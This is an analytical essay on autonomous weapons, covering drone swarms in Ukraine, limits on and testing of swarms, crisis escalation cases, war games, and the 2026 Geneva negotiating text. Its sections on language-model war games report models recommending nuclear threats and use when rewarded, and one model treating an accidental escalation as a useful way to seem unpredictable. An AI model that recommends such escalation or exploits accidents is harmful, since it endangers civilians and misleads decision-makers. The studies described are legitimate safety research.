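The most common form of autonomy in Ukraine guides a drone over the last stretch to a target its pilot has already picked. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) relays findings by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that this terminal guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine. It makes the effects of an attack easier to foresee, because fewer drones miss and explode elsewhere.

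Swarm software is in regular use, mostly with very small groups of drones. A Wall Street Journal report, summarised by The Decoder, describes a reconnaissance drone and two bomber drones that use Swarmer's software. An operator marks an area, and the drones coordinate to determine which one attacks and when. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded the networks. It also reports Swarmer's statement that people approve the strikes. If so, the software does not choose the target.

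Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that Swarmer's technology has been used in more than 100,000 missions since April 2024. The figure does not show how many involved several drones coordinating. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. RUSI uses "swarms" to mean groups that react to new situations by themselves, so both claims can be true.

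Other weapons do seem to pick their own targets. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and has kept using it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian engineers found no parts in it for communicating with an operator. The drones appear to recognise each other by visual markings. Drones that coordinate by sight have no radio link that can be jammed, but without one their operators cannot recall them.

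The best-documented deaths happened in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts concluded that operators had sent the drone to that station and that its software then chose the exact target, perhaps the propane tanks. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas do not prove that the software chose the target, because a drone could follow a programmed route. The unencrypted code was better evidence because, the experts said, it showed what the drone had learned to recognise and attack. The evidence comes from one side in the war, though reporters saw similar computers in two other drones.

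The drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building. People had chosen to send an explosive to a petrol station in a city, and bystander deaths were easy to foresee, whatever the software did in the last seconds.

In June 2026 a drone manufacturer described a 2024 test in Ukraine in which ten drones flew with no link or video and attacked whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed, and McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* notes doubts about whether the drones really selected their targets.

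Ukraine can launch hundreds of its Hornet loitering munitions towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them, according to a Janes expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). The expert does not say whether a person confirms each target. If nobody does, the calculation for 200 attacks is no longer hypothetical. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, said in December that automatic target recognition produces many false positives and that nobody should use it without human involvement, according to OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*.

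### Four limits and what they cost

A commander who cannot predict each attack can still restrict where, when, against what and how often the swarm attacks.

Confining the drones to a smaller area exposes fewer civilians. At 20 civilians per square kilometre, a box 10 kilometres on each side contains 2,000 of them, and a box 5 kilometres on each side contains 500. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor, argues in Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that keeping such a drone to places without civilians avoids almost the whole problem of distinction, though he acknowledges that it does not solve the problem of wounded or surrendering soldiers. The boundary also needs a margin, because a drone flying without satellite navigation can misjudge its position. If its error is 2 per cent of the distance flown, it may be 400 metres out after 20 kilometres. The military disadvantage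 of a box is that enemy vehicles are safe once they leave it, and their drivers may work out where it ends.

The longer a swarm operates, the more the situation can change and the more checks its software makes. If 50 drones each check four vehicles a minute, they make 12,000 checks in an hour. One false alarm in every 1,000 checks would produce 12 false alarms, and a half-hour limit would cut that to six. But some weapons are useful because they can wait for a target. The Israeli Harpy can circle for up to nine hours because radar crews switch off their equipment to hide from it, as The Verge explains. With a half-hour limit, a crew could keep its radar off until the time ran out.

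The types of target a swarm may attack determine who is likely to be harmed by a mistake. Zak Kallenborn, a drone analyst, told The Verge that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but that an AI system might mistake the child for a soldier. A swarm that attacks only radars is therefore much easier to trust than one that attacks people or trucks, but it is also much less useful to an army whose enemy moves on foot and in civilian vehicles.

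A limit on the number of attacks is the only one of the four that works even if the software is wrong about everything. A swarm limited to 20 attacks can make at most 20 wrong ones. The commander can also release the attacks in batches and have someone inspect the results of the first 20 before allowing more. If a shared fault causes errors in 20 per cent of attacks, the first batch has a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one. Batches work well against shared faults, which do the most damage. They do little about independent errors, since at an error rate of 1 per cent the first batch has only an 18 per cent chance of containing one. Inspection also takes time and needs a camera over the target, and the pause gives the enemy a chance to move or shoot back. Attacking in batches would also prevent an army from launching 200 simultaneous attacks to overwhelm air defences.

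### How many drones one person can supervise

Fan-out is researchers' term for the number of robots one person can manage. A simple estimate is the time a robot can work unattended divided by the time it then needs attention, plus one. If a drone can fly unattended for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person can manage ten drones.

One operator can supervise several drones only if they need attention at different times. UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies* (2026) describes Ukrainian cargo drones that take off one after another and fly by themselves until the operator takes over for the last few minutes. One unit doubled its deliveries in a month. If the drones in a swarm all attack at once, the operator may have time to check only one or two of the attacks properly.

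In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16. Julie Adams and colleagues later reported that one person had supervised a swarm of more than 100 robots in US field exercises. The supervisor assigned general tasks, such as surrounding a building, and did not approve attacks. The two results are compatible because directing a group takes far less attention than judging what each member is about to do. Longo adds that operators see a filtered and combined picture of the swarm, which could hide one drone going wrong.

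Swarms used in combat are still small. Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, said one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones but actual numbers were lower, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025). An officer told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that his unit usually flew three, while other units had used up to eight and tests had reached 25. The software cut the crew from nine people to three, which is still one person per drone in a group of three.

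### What an investigator would need

Suppose one drone in a swarm of 50 destroys a bus. Its log may record only that it won the bidding for "target 31". To find out why, an investigator needs the log of the drone that first labelled the bus, the messages that spread the label and the other drones' bids. The drones' clocks must also agree. If the drones exchange bids every half second and their clocks differ by two seconds, the investigator can't use the timestamps to put the messages in order.

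The investigator also needs the exact software version and the settings for that mission, including the area, the target profile and the minimum score. With these and the recorded sensor data, engineers could replay the attack to see whether the mistake recurs. This is much harder if the software learns in flight, because the version that attacked may have been destroyed with the drone. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly could not pass the testing that armies must do before fielding a weapon.

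Much of this evidence can disappear for ordinary reasons. An attack drone destroys its own memory when it explodes. Drones that keep radio silence to avoid jammers do not transmit their logs, and companies update software often and may not keep old versions. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned much because some drones failed to explode and nobody had encrypted the computer, but they could easily have neither advantage with the next model. The army that launched the drones has the settings, the country they hit has the wreckage, and neither is likely to share during a war. An army could send a copy of each drone's log to a recorder drone that does not attack, though this would add some radio traffic. Longo warns that records can also demonstrate control on paper without helping anyone exercise it.

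### Tests of a swarm's limits

An army could learn a good deal about a swarm's errors before using it in war. It could place real launchers, civilian lorries and buses on a test range and fly many short missions in different weather and terrain. The test report should give the number of errors in each mission, including the worst, as well as the average.

Testers should then try to break the limits. They could jam the links halfway through, split the swarm in two and feed false positions to several drones, then check whether any drone left the area or attacked after the time ran out, and whether the two halves together exceeded the permitted number of attacks. They could also order the swarm to stop at a random moment and count the attacks that still followed. If 30 drones attack after the order, having a human on the loop provides little protection. The crew should be the size the army plans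 to use, and testers should introduce a shared fault without telling the crew, then count the wrong attacks that happen before someone notices. These tests would not show how the swarm would behave against an enemy swarm running software the testers don't know.

Finally, testers could give investigators the logs from only two-thirds of the drones, as if the rest had exploded, and ask them which drone attacked the bus, which drone first mislabelled it and who chose the settings. The range's cameras and records would show whether their answers were right.

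## Whether automated forces escalate in crises, war games and simulations

No flash war has happened yet, so the evidence on whether opposing automated forces would escalate is indirect. Past crises had real stakes, but no well-known one involved machines on both sides firing back at each other. In a war game, researchers can change one detail and replay the crisis, although the players know that nobody will die. Simulations with language models, the software behind chatbots, are cheap enough to run thousands of times, but their results may depend more on the rules and instructions than on anything that would carry over to a war.

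### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors, but he correctly reported a malfunction instead. As Rodriguez recounts in the 80,000 Hours interview with Scharre, Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would empty the silos rather than begin with five missiles. He later said he had also distrusted Oko because it was new, and Soviet ground radars showed nothing.

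Invented numbers show how much this reasoning could matter. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 1,000, Oko was certain to detect one, and it gave a false alarm on 1 night in 100. An alarm would mean a 9 per cent chance of a real attack. If only 1 in 50 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, an alarm showing that few would mean a 0.4 per cent chance. A computer could do this calculation faster than Petrov, but someone would have to supply the 1-in-50 estimate. Scharre points out that nobody has data on what a surprise attack looks like, so engineers could not train a system on real examples or check its estimates.

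The Soviet Union tried to automate part of this judgement in the 1980s. A system called VRYAN collected possible signs of an American attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. According to Scharre, KGB agents had an incentive to send reports whether or not they had found anything, so much of the data was bogus.

Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes two ways in which AI could leave no officer like Petrov to stop a false alarm. A government could cut its watch officers, or the officers it kept could show automation bias. Automation bias may grow as software improves, because officers have less reason to doubt a system that has been right for years. Horowitz also gives the opposite argument, that faster detection could give leaders more time to think, and says there is not enough evidence to settle the question.

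Petrov's story is good evidence that a person can catch an error a machine has missed, but weaker evidence that he prevented a nuclear war. Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch, and nobody knows whether they would have.

### Drones over Hormuz and Poland

On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries and then cancelled them. He said he had learned that about 150 people would die, which he considered disproportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. American media reported that US forces carried out a cyberattack instead.

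The Guards' aerospace commander also claimed restraint, saying that an American patrol plane with about 35 people on board had been flying near the drone and that his forces had chosen not to shoot at it. Both men had reasons to describe themselves as careful, and Trump may not have wanted a war. Still, in both accounts an empty aircraft was a different kind of target from one with people inside.

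Automation could have removed this restraint even if Iran had acted the same way. If the United States had kept munitions circling nearby that automatically attacked any radar guiding a missile at an American aircraft, they might have killed the radar's crew within minutes, before Trump could ask how many people would die. Iran would then have had deaths to avenge, even though shooting down the drone had killed no one.

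People do not always show such restraint. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. The same aerospace commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. A human operator with so little time and no working link to headquarters may be no safer than a machine.

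In Poland, governments had much more time. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones crossed into the country, and Polish and Dutch fighter pilots shot down up to four of them. Most of the drones appear to have been cheap decoys without warheads. Poland called the incursion deliberate, Russia denied targeting Polish territory, and Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. Poland asked its NATO allies for formal consultations, and two days later NATO announced extra patrols. Nobody died, and Polish newspapers reported that the worst damage, to a house in the village of Wyryki, probably came from a missile fired by a Polish fighter jet.

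Escalation in Poland was slower because there were no deaths to avenge, governments could spend days arguing about what Russia had intended, and the pilots attacked the drones but not their launch sites. Automatic guns that shoot only at incoming drones would not have changed this, but a system that automatically fired at the launch sites would have attacked Russia before anyone knew whether the drones had strayed off course.

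These cases show what can slow a crisis, but not how often it does. People remember them as near misses because they ended without a war, so they are a biased sample. In all three, someone had time to hold back a response, and automated responses are designed to remove that time.

### War games with people

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game that tried to reflect the speed of machines. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the game, which was set during a crisis involving the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea, in a future where armed forces rely far more on autonomous systems. People played the governments and could decide how much autonomy to give their machines.

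The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed how autonomous their forces were to show resolve, much as a government might put troops on alert. This is worrying because it gives machines the most freedom to act when the crisis is most tense. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

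The game shows that experienced people can imagine how fast machines could lead to a wider war, and that they will take risks with autonomy as a conflict escalates. It cannot establish how likely such a war is, because it is only one game and the people who ran it had to decide how weapons that did not yet exist would behave.

*Wargame of Drones* (2022), by MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, used a design better suited to testing cause and effect. National security professionals played versions of the same crisis in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Groups that had lost a drone chose milder responses, and a separate survey experiment supported the result. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and attributes it partly to calculation and partly to emotion, since a lost drone leaves no dead or captured pilot to create anger and pressure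 for revenge.

His finding fits what Trump said in 2019, and it is more convincing than that anecdote because the games differed in the type of aircraft lost. But a group of people discussed and chose every response, so the games show how leaders react to losing a drone, not how an automatic system would. They also involved one aircraft rather than, say, fifty drones protecting a fleet.

The two sets of games are consistent with each other. Lin-Greenberg's players had time to notice that nobody had died, while some of the escalation in RAND's game happened before players had time to consider what had happened.

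A third game included an accident with an automated weapon. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, they recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and they also varied what they said about its crew's training. In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired, causing casualties among China's maritime militia.

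Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on what the human teams recommended. With only about 12 teams for each combination, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who expects commanders to set tighter rules for less reliable weapons. After the accident, the teams' responses did depend on whether China seemed to want to escalate or preserve the status quo. The accident alone therefore did not determine what followed, because players could still respond to the other side's behaviour if they had time to see it.

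### Early tests with language models

Lamparth and colleagues then had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, play the same game in the roles of the human teams. They simulated 80 games for each version of the set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon pick targets. The simulated discussions among advisers showed what the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, so the models were poor substitutes for people who disagree.

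*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports on war games played entirely by language models. In each game, eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model summarized the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations. All five escalated at times, even when the game began without a conflict, and they tended to build up arms against each other. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive, but it was the only model not trained on human feedback, and the researchers did not regard it as representative of products in use.

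Rivera and colleagues warned that the written instructions they gave the models probably affected the results. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter tested this with a small model, Mistral-7B, in a simplified version of the same game, running each version ten times. Making the model's choices less random cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling it to write down ways to calm the situation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes, which had made up about 1 in 400 actions in the original version.

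Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results show that a few dozen words can make a model much less aggressive. But an official can also make a model more aggressive this way, perhaps without meaning to, and even the improved versions escalated somewhat.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne (2026), who studies strategy at King's College London, had newer models lead rival nuclear powers in a longer contest. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The two actions took effect together and could be quite different from what the models had announced.

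At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a small one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

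GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six games without a deadline, and in every game with a known final turn. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not completely separate their effect from that of the story.

How far a game escalated also depended on which models were paired. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and posturing, while two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons on the fourth turn and finished the game on the seventh. This fits Altmann and Sauer's warning that nobody can predict how two automated opponents will interact by studying each one separately.

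Payne also added accidents, which make his games more relevant to flash wars. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with something one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents that replaced less extreme choices. If each move carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one accident in ten moves is 65 per cent. A government that keeps making nuclear threats would therefore run a growing risk of accidental escalation even if it never intended to carry them out, although Payne invented the accident rate.

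Some models treated their own accidents as an advantage. In one game, GPT-5.2's reasoning was that an accidental escalation might make the model seem unpredictable to its opponent. A real government might also try to exploit such an accident, or it might call the other side to explain the mistake.

The rules help to explain these results. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough lead won the game. A model therefore lost territory if it backed down and its opponent did not. Real leaders also fear looking weak, but a government that uses a nuclear weapon may lose allies, trade and its own cities, and a simple score can't reflect all of those losses. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

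### One model, very different answers

Two studies from August 2026 show how much depends on the design. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. They varied the country each model was advising, added sentences about threats to some prompts, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

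The models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of these answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, and the researchers had no human answers for comparison.

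Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a much harsher scenario. Nine models advised a country that had armed its nuclear weapons against an opponent that had none. A launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The prompt included the fact that the country's leaders expected to win but did not mention civilians. Each model made one choice per run, with 30 runs in each of four languages and three situations.

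Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the language, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate varied with the language. When the two sides were evenly matched, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93 to 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have influenced the model, but cannot inspect the training data to check.

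GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these recent studies, which makes it possible to compare the designs.

| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice among five options, with no points for winning | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns, with territory going to the more forceful side | About 17% of games |
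| Payne, with a deadline | The same rules, but the game ends on a known turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One choice, in which launching wins without retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

Some of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. A model that chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of its decisions would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, if each decision were independent. That could account for GPT-5.2's behaviour without a deadline, but not with one. Most of the difference must come from the situation, including what counted as winning.

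Together, the studies indicate that some models will recommend extreme violence when their instructions reward it, and that calm answers in one test do not guarantee calm answers in another. These percentages are therefore not fixed facts about GPT-5.2, let alone about automated forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* similarly warns that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model would make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation. An army that bought a model because it did well in Jensen's test would still have to test the version it planned to use, with its own instructions and data.

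### What the simulations leave out

In Rivera's game each turn represents a day, and in Payne's, actions take effect only after both sides have chosen, so a model that answers in a millisecond has no advantage over one that takes an hour. The simulations therefore leave out speed, which the idea of a flash war depends on.

The simulations also test language models in the wrong role, as presidents or their advisers, whereas a flash war would begin with the software that controls weapons. The software in a munition that attacks radars does not factor in its country's reputation or estimate what an enemy leader believes. A dramatic story cannot make such software more aggressive, but the software also cannot detect that a situation is absurd.

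The simulations are more relevant to what would happen after the first exchange of fire. Leaders would want advice within minutes, and their staff might ask a language model for options, as American forces reportedly did for targets in Iran. A model that readily suggests nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. To find out whether its advice would change a leader's decision, researchers would have to compare people who receive the advice with people who do not. Jensen and colleagues leave such research on people working with machines to future studies.

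### When cheap losses calm and fast replies inflame

Lin-Greenberg's games and the Hormuz and Poland incidents suggest that losing drones can calm a crisis, while RAND's game suggests that automatic forces can widen one. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends mainly on who decides how to respond and what the response hits.

Losing drones is unlikely to cause escalation when only a few are lost in peacetime, no one dies, a person decides what to do next, and the drones were not protecting something vital. Real incidents support this, although there are few of them. If the drones were guarding a submarine that carries nuclear missiles, however, their owner might see their destruction as the start of an attack on the submarine.

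Fast replies are likely to dominate in the conditions that favour a flash war, when forces are close together and allowed to fire back at crewed targets without approval. Only RAND's game and reasoning about incentives directly support this claim.

The two effects could also follow one another. Suppose two swarms destroy each other over empty sea in three minutes, perhaps without either government wanting the fight. Both governments have lost only machines, and Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that their leaders would find it easier to stop there than if sailors had died. They would lose that advantage if one munition hit a crewed frigate. The most dangerous arrangement may therefore be a mixture of crewed and uncrewed forces in the same place, which is how most navies would probably use drones.

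Cheap drones could still raise the overall risk of war by making incidents more common. Suppose, hypothetically, that crewed patrols lead to two shootdowns in ten years, each with a 10 per cent chance of starting a war. Drones cut that chance to 2 per cent, but governments send them to so many disputed places that there are 20 shootdowns over the same period. The expected number of wars doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4. Lin-Greenberg's result therefore does not by itself show that drones are stabilising.

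### What would settle the question

A war game could test both effects at once. Teams would face the same crisis, but some would lose a drone and others a crewed aircraft. In half the games, the team would have to approve any reply, while in the other half weapons would reply automatically under rules the team had set beforehand. Speed would be the stronger force if the calming effect of drones disappeared when replies were automatic. If teams ended up in a wider war in 20 per cent of games with approval and 40 per cent without it, researchers would need about 80 teams for each of the four combinations to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is about 320 teams in total, compared with the 48 that Lamparth and colleagues had.

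People cannot realistically imitate a weapon's control software, so engineers would have to test the software itself. Two groups could each write control software for a swarm without seeing the other's code, then connect the programs in a simulator and run thousands of encounters with false alarms, jamming and lost drones. They would measure how large each reply was compared with the attack it answered, how long it took, and whether a person could stop it in time. If replies shrank in nearly every pairing, including those designed to cause trouble, there would be much less reason to fear a flash war. Armies could run such tests on their own systems now.

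Real incidents would provide the best check on war games and simulations. Governments would need to record every encounter between uncrewed forces, including the many in which nothing happened, because a list of dramatic cases cannot show how often encounters turn violent. Each record should give the time between the first shot and the reply, the person or rule that authorised the reply, and whether anyone died. Fighting between drones in Ukraine could show whether automatic exchanges tend to grow or die out, but not whether they would start a war, because Russia and Ukraine are already at war. Researchers would need records from places such as the Taiwan Strait or the Baltic, where armed forces meet regularly in peacetime, to study that question.

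## Whether the 2026 Geneva text would close the gaps

Governments have one agreed text on autonomous weapons. The GGE, the group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the CCW, adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, and diplomats will work from it for the next two years. It contains sensible limits on what a commander may let a swarm do, but almost nothing on approving machine-generated targets, keeping logs, compensating victims or stopping two automated forces from provoking each other.

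### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's members held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the GGE (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). By 2019 the group had adopted eleven guiding principles, including that people cannot delegate responsibility for obeying IHL to machines (Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*). The 2021 Review Conference sent the subject back to the experts after Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits (Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*). In 2023 members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the rolling text, and delegates spent 30 days in formal meetings on the task between 2024 and 2026. In September 2025,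 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft (Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). A year later, 76 states favoured negotiations.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The fullest wording available is in an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. Later changes appear in the UN's unofficial machine transcripts and in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which summarises the adopted version. Phrases from the December draft may therefore differ from the final text.

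### Which weapons count

The December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". By September the key words were "is capable of". According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said for the record on the last afternoon that the group understood these words to mean that only a system's abilities matter. The group had considered proposals to define LAWS by their purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

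A Patriot battery with an automatic mode is therefore a LAWS even when its crew approves every shot. This would help investigators, who often cannot tell from the wreckage which mode a weapon was in. They would not have to prove that someone had switched on its autonomous functions before asking whether the army had reviewed and tested them.

The definition exempts weapons that attack a specific group of targets. In den Bosch explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined this group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they choose only a category, such as tanks of a certain model, and the weapon selects which tanks to hit, the weapon is still a LAWS. The American directive makes the same distinction. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch had proposed the word "specific" during the final session, with support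 from Nigeria. Without that word, an army could have called all the tanks in a province a group of targets, and the definition would have excluded most loitering munitions.

A government could still stretch the exception, because this explanation is only a statement by the chair. In the Zaporizhzhia attack of July 2026, operators apparently sent the drone to a petrol station and let its software choose the exact target. Russia could argue that the station and everything in it were a specific group.

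The weapon must also be able to kill. A representative of Nottingham University objected that IHL protects civilian objects as well as lives and that the definition should not rank one above the other. A munition that attacks radars would still count, since it can kill the radar's crew. An automated jammer or cyber weapon that cannot kill anyone probably would not count, although exchanges between such systems could be among the fastest.

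### Bans that mostly repeat the law

The December draft has three bans on the use of LAWS. The first covers systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. The second applies when an army cannot anticipate and limit a system's effects in an attack as IHL requires in the circumstances. The third prohibits aiming a LAWS at civilians.

The rule about anticipating and limiting effects is the most useful, because it applies to a weapon that is lawful in one place but unpredictable in another. An army that had tested a swarm only in summer could break this rule by releasing it in low winter sun, even if the swarm's average error rate was low. The rule is harder to apply to the loitering munition that hit the ambulance, because its commander knew the error rate and had limited the mission to two hours, so she could claim to have complied.

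On their second-last day, delegates argued over how to word the bans. Russia wanted to replace "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used" in all three bans, and called the change stylistic. Norway, Switzerland, Austria and others wanted to keep the prohibition explicit because they favour a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Norway admitted that the two versions mean more or less the same. Russia seems to have succeeded on at least the first two bans, since Türkiye listed their paragraphs the next day among those worded with "must".

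The removal of the paragraph on making and selling these weapons was a larger loss. Under the December text, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any LAWS that could not be used lawfully, apart from small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that In den Bosch removed the paragraph on the morning of 3 September. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand and others regretted the deletion, and Germany said it still considered the subject an integral part of future negotiations.

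Without the paragraph, a government could build a stockpile of unlawful weapons, or sell them to a state with a worse army, and not violate the text until it used one. Inspectors and journalists can sometimes learn about a factory or a sale years before a war, whereas evidence of use usually comes after people have died.

In August, the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Earlier drafts had contained a version of that limit, but it was gone by July. The ICRC argued that without such additions the text would merely restate IHL. There is no sign that delegates accepted either proposal, and after the November conference the ICRC was still calling for a ban on weapons that target people.

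Even these additions would not prevent every mistake. The munition that hit the ambulance was designed to find rocket launchers, which are military by nature, so it would have been lawful under both proposals. An army would still have to find out what its software misidentifies as a launcher.

### Human judgement and control

Under the December draft, people must exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over how an army uses a LAWS and what effects the weapon has. The United States has long opposed fixed formulas of this kind. In September the chair used "control and human judgment". The Nottingham representative complained that "human" no longer appeared before "control", although Stop Killer Robots thought the 3 September draft still made clear that people exercise the control.

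The practical measures matter more than the formula. The December draft has these:

- Commanders operate the weapon within a responsible chain of command, and a person assesses the legal duties that apply.
- They limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission settings without a person, including by learning during the mission.
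- People can deactivate it in time, or it destroys or disables itself.

The text's limits on targets, time, area and number are the same four that make a swarm's effects manageable. Its rule against learning during a mission answers the strongest form of Matthias's argument, because the weapon would attack using the settings that engineers had tested. The rule doesn't help if the engineers didn't understand what the network had learned before it was frozen.

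It is less certain how firm these measures are. The draft of 3 September included the words "as feasible" in a paragraph on the factors people should consider when exercising judgement. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Sri Lanka warned that the phrase could turn a legal duty into a preference and excuse unmonitored attacks in intense fighting. Stop Killer Robots feared that governments could treat the measures as a list of options. Delegates took these paragraphs into an informal session that evening. Whatever they decided about "as feasible", a state that wants to do little can choose wide limits and call them appropriate to the context.

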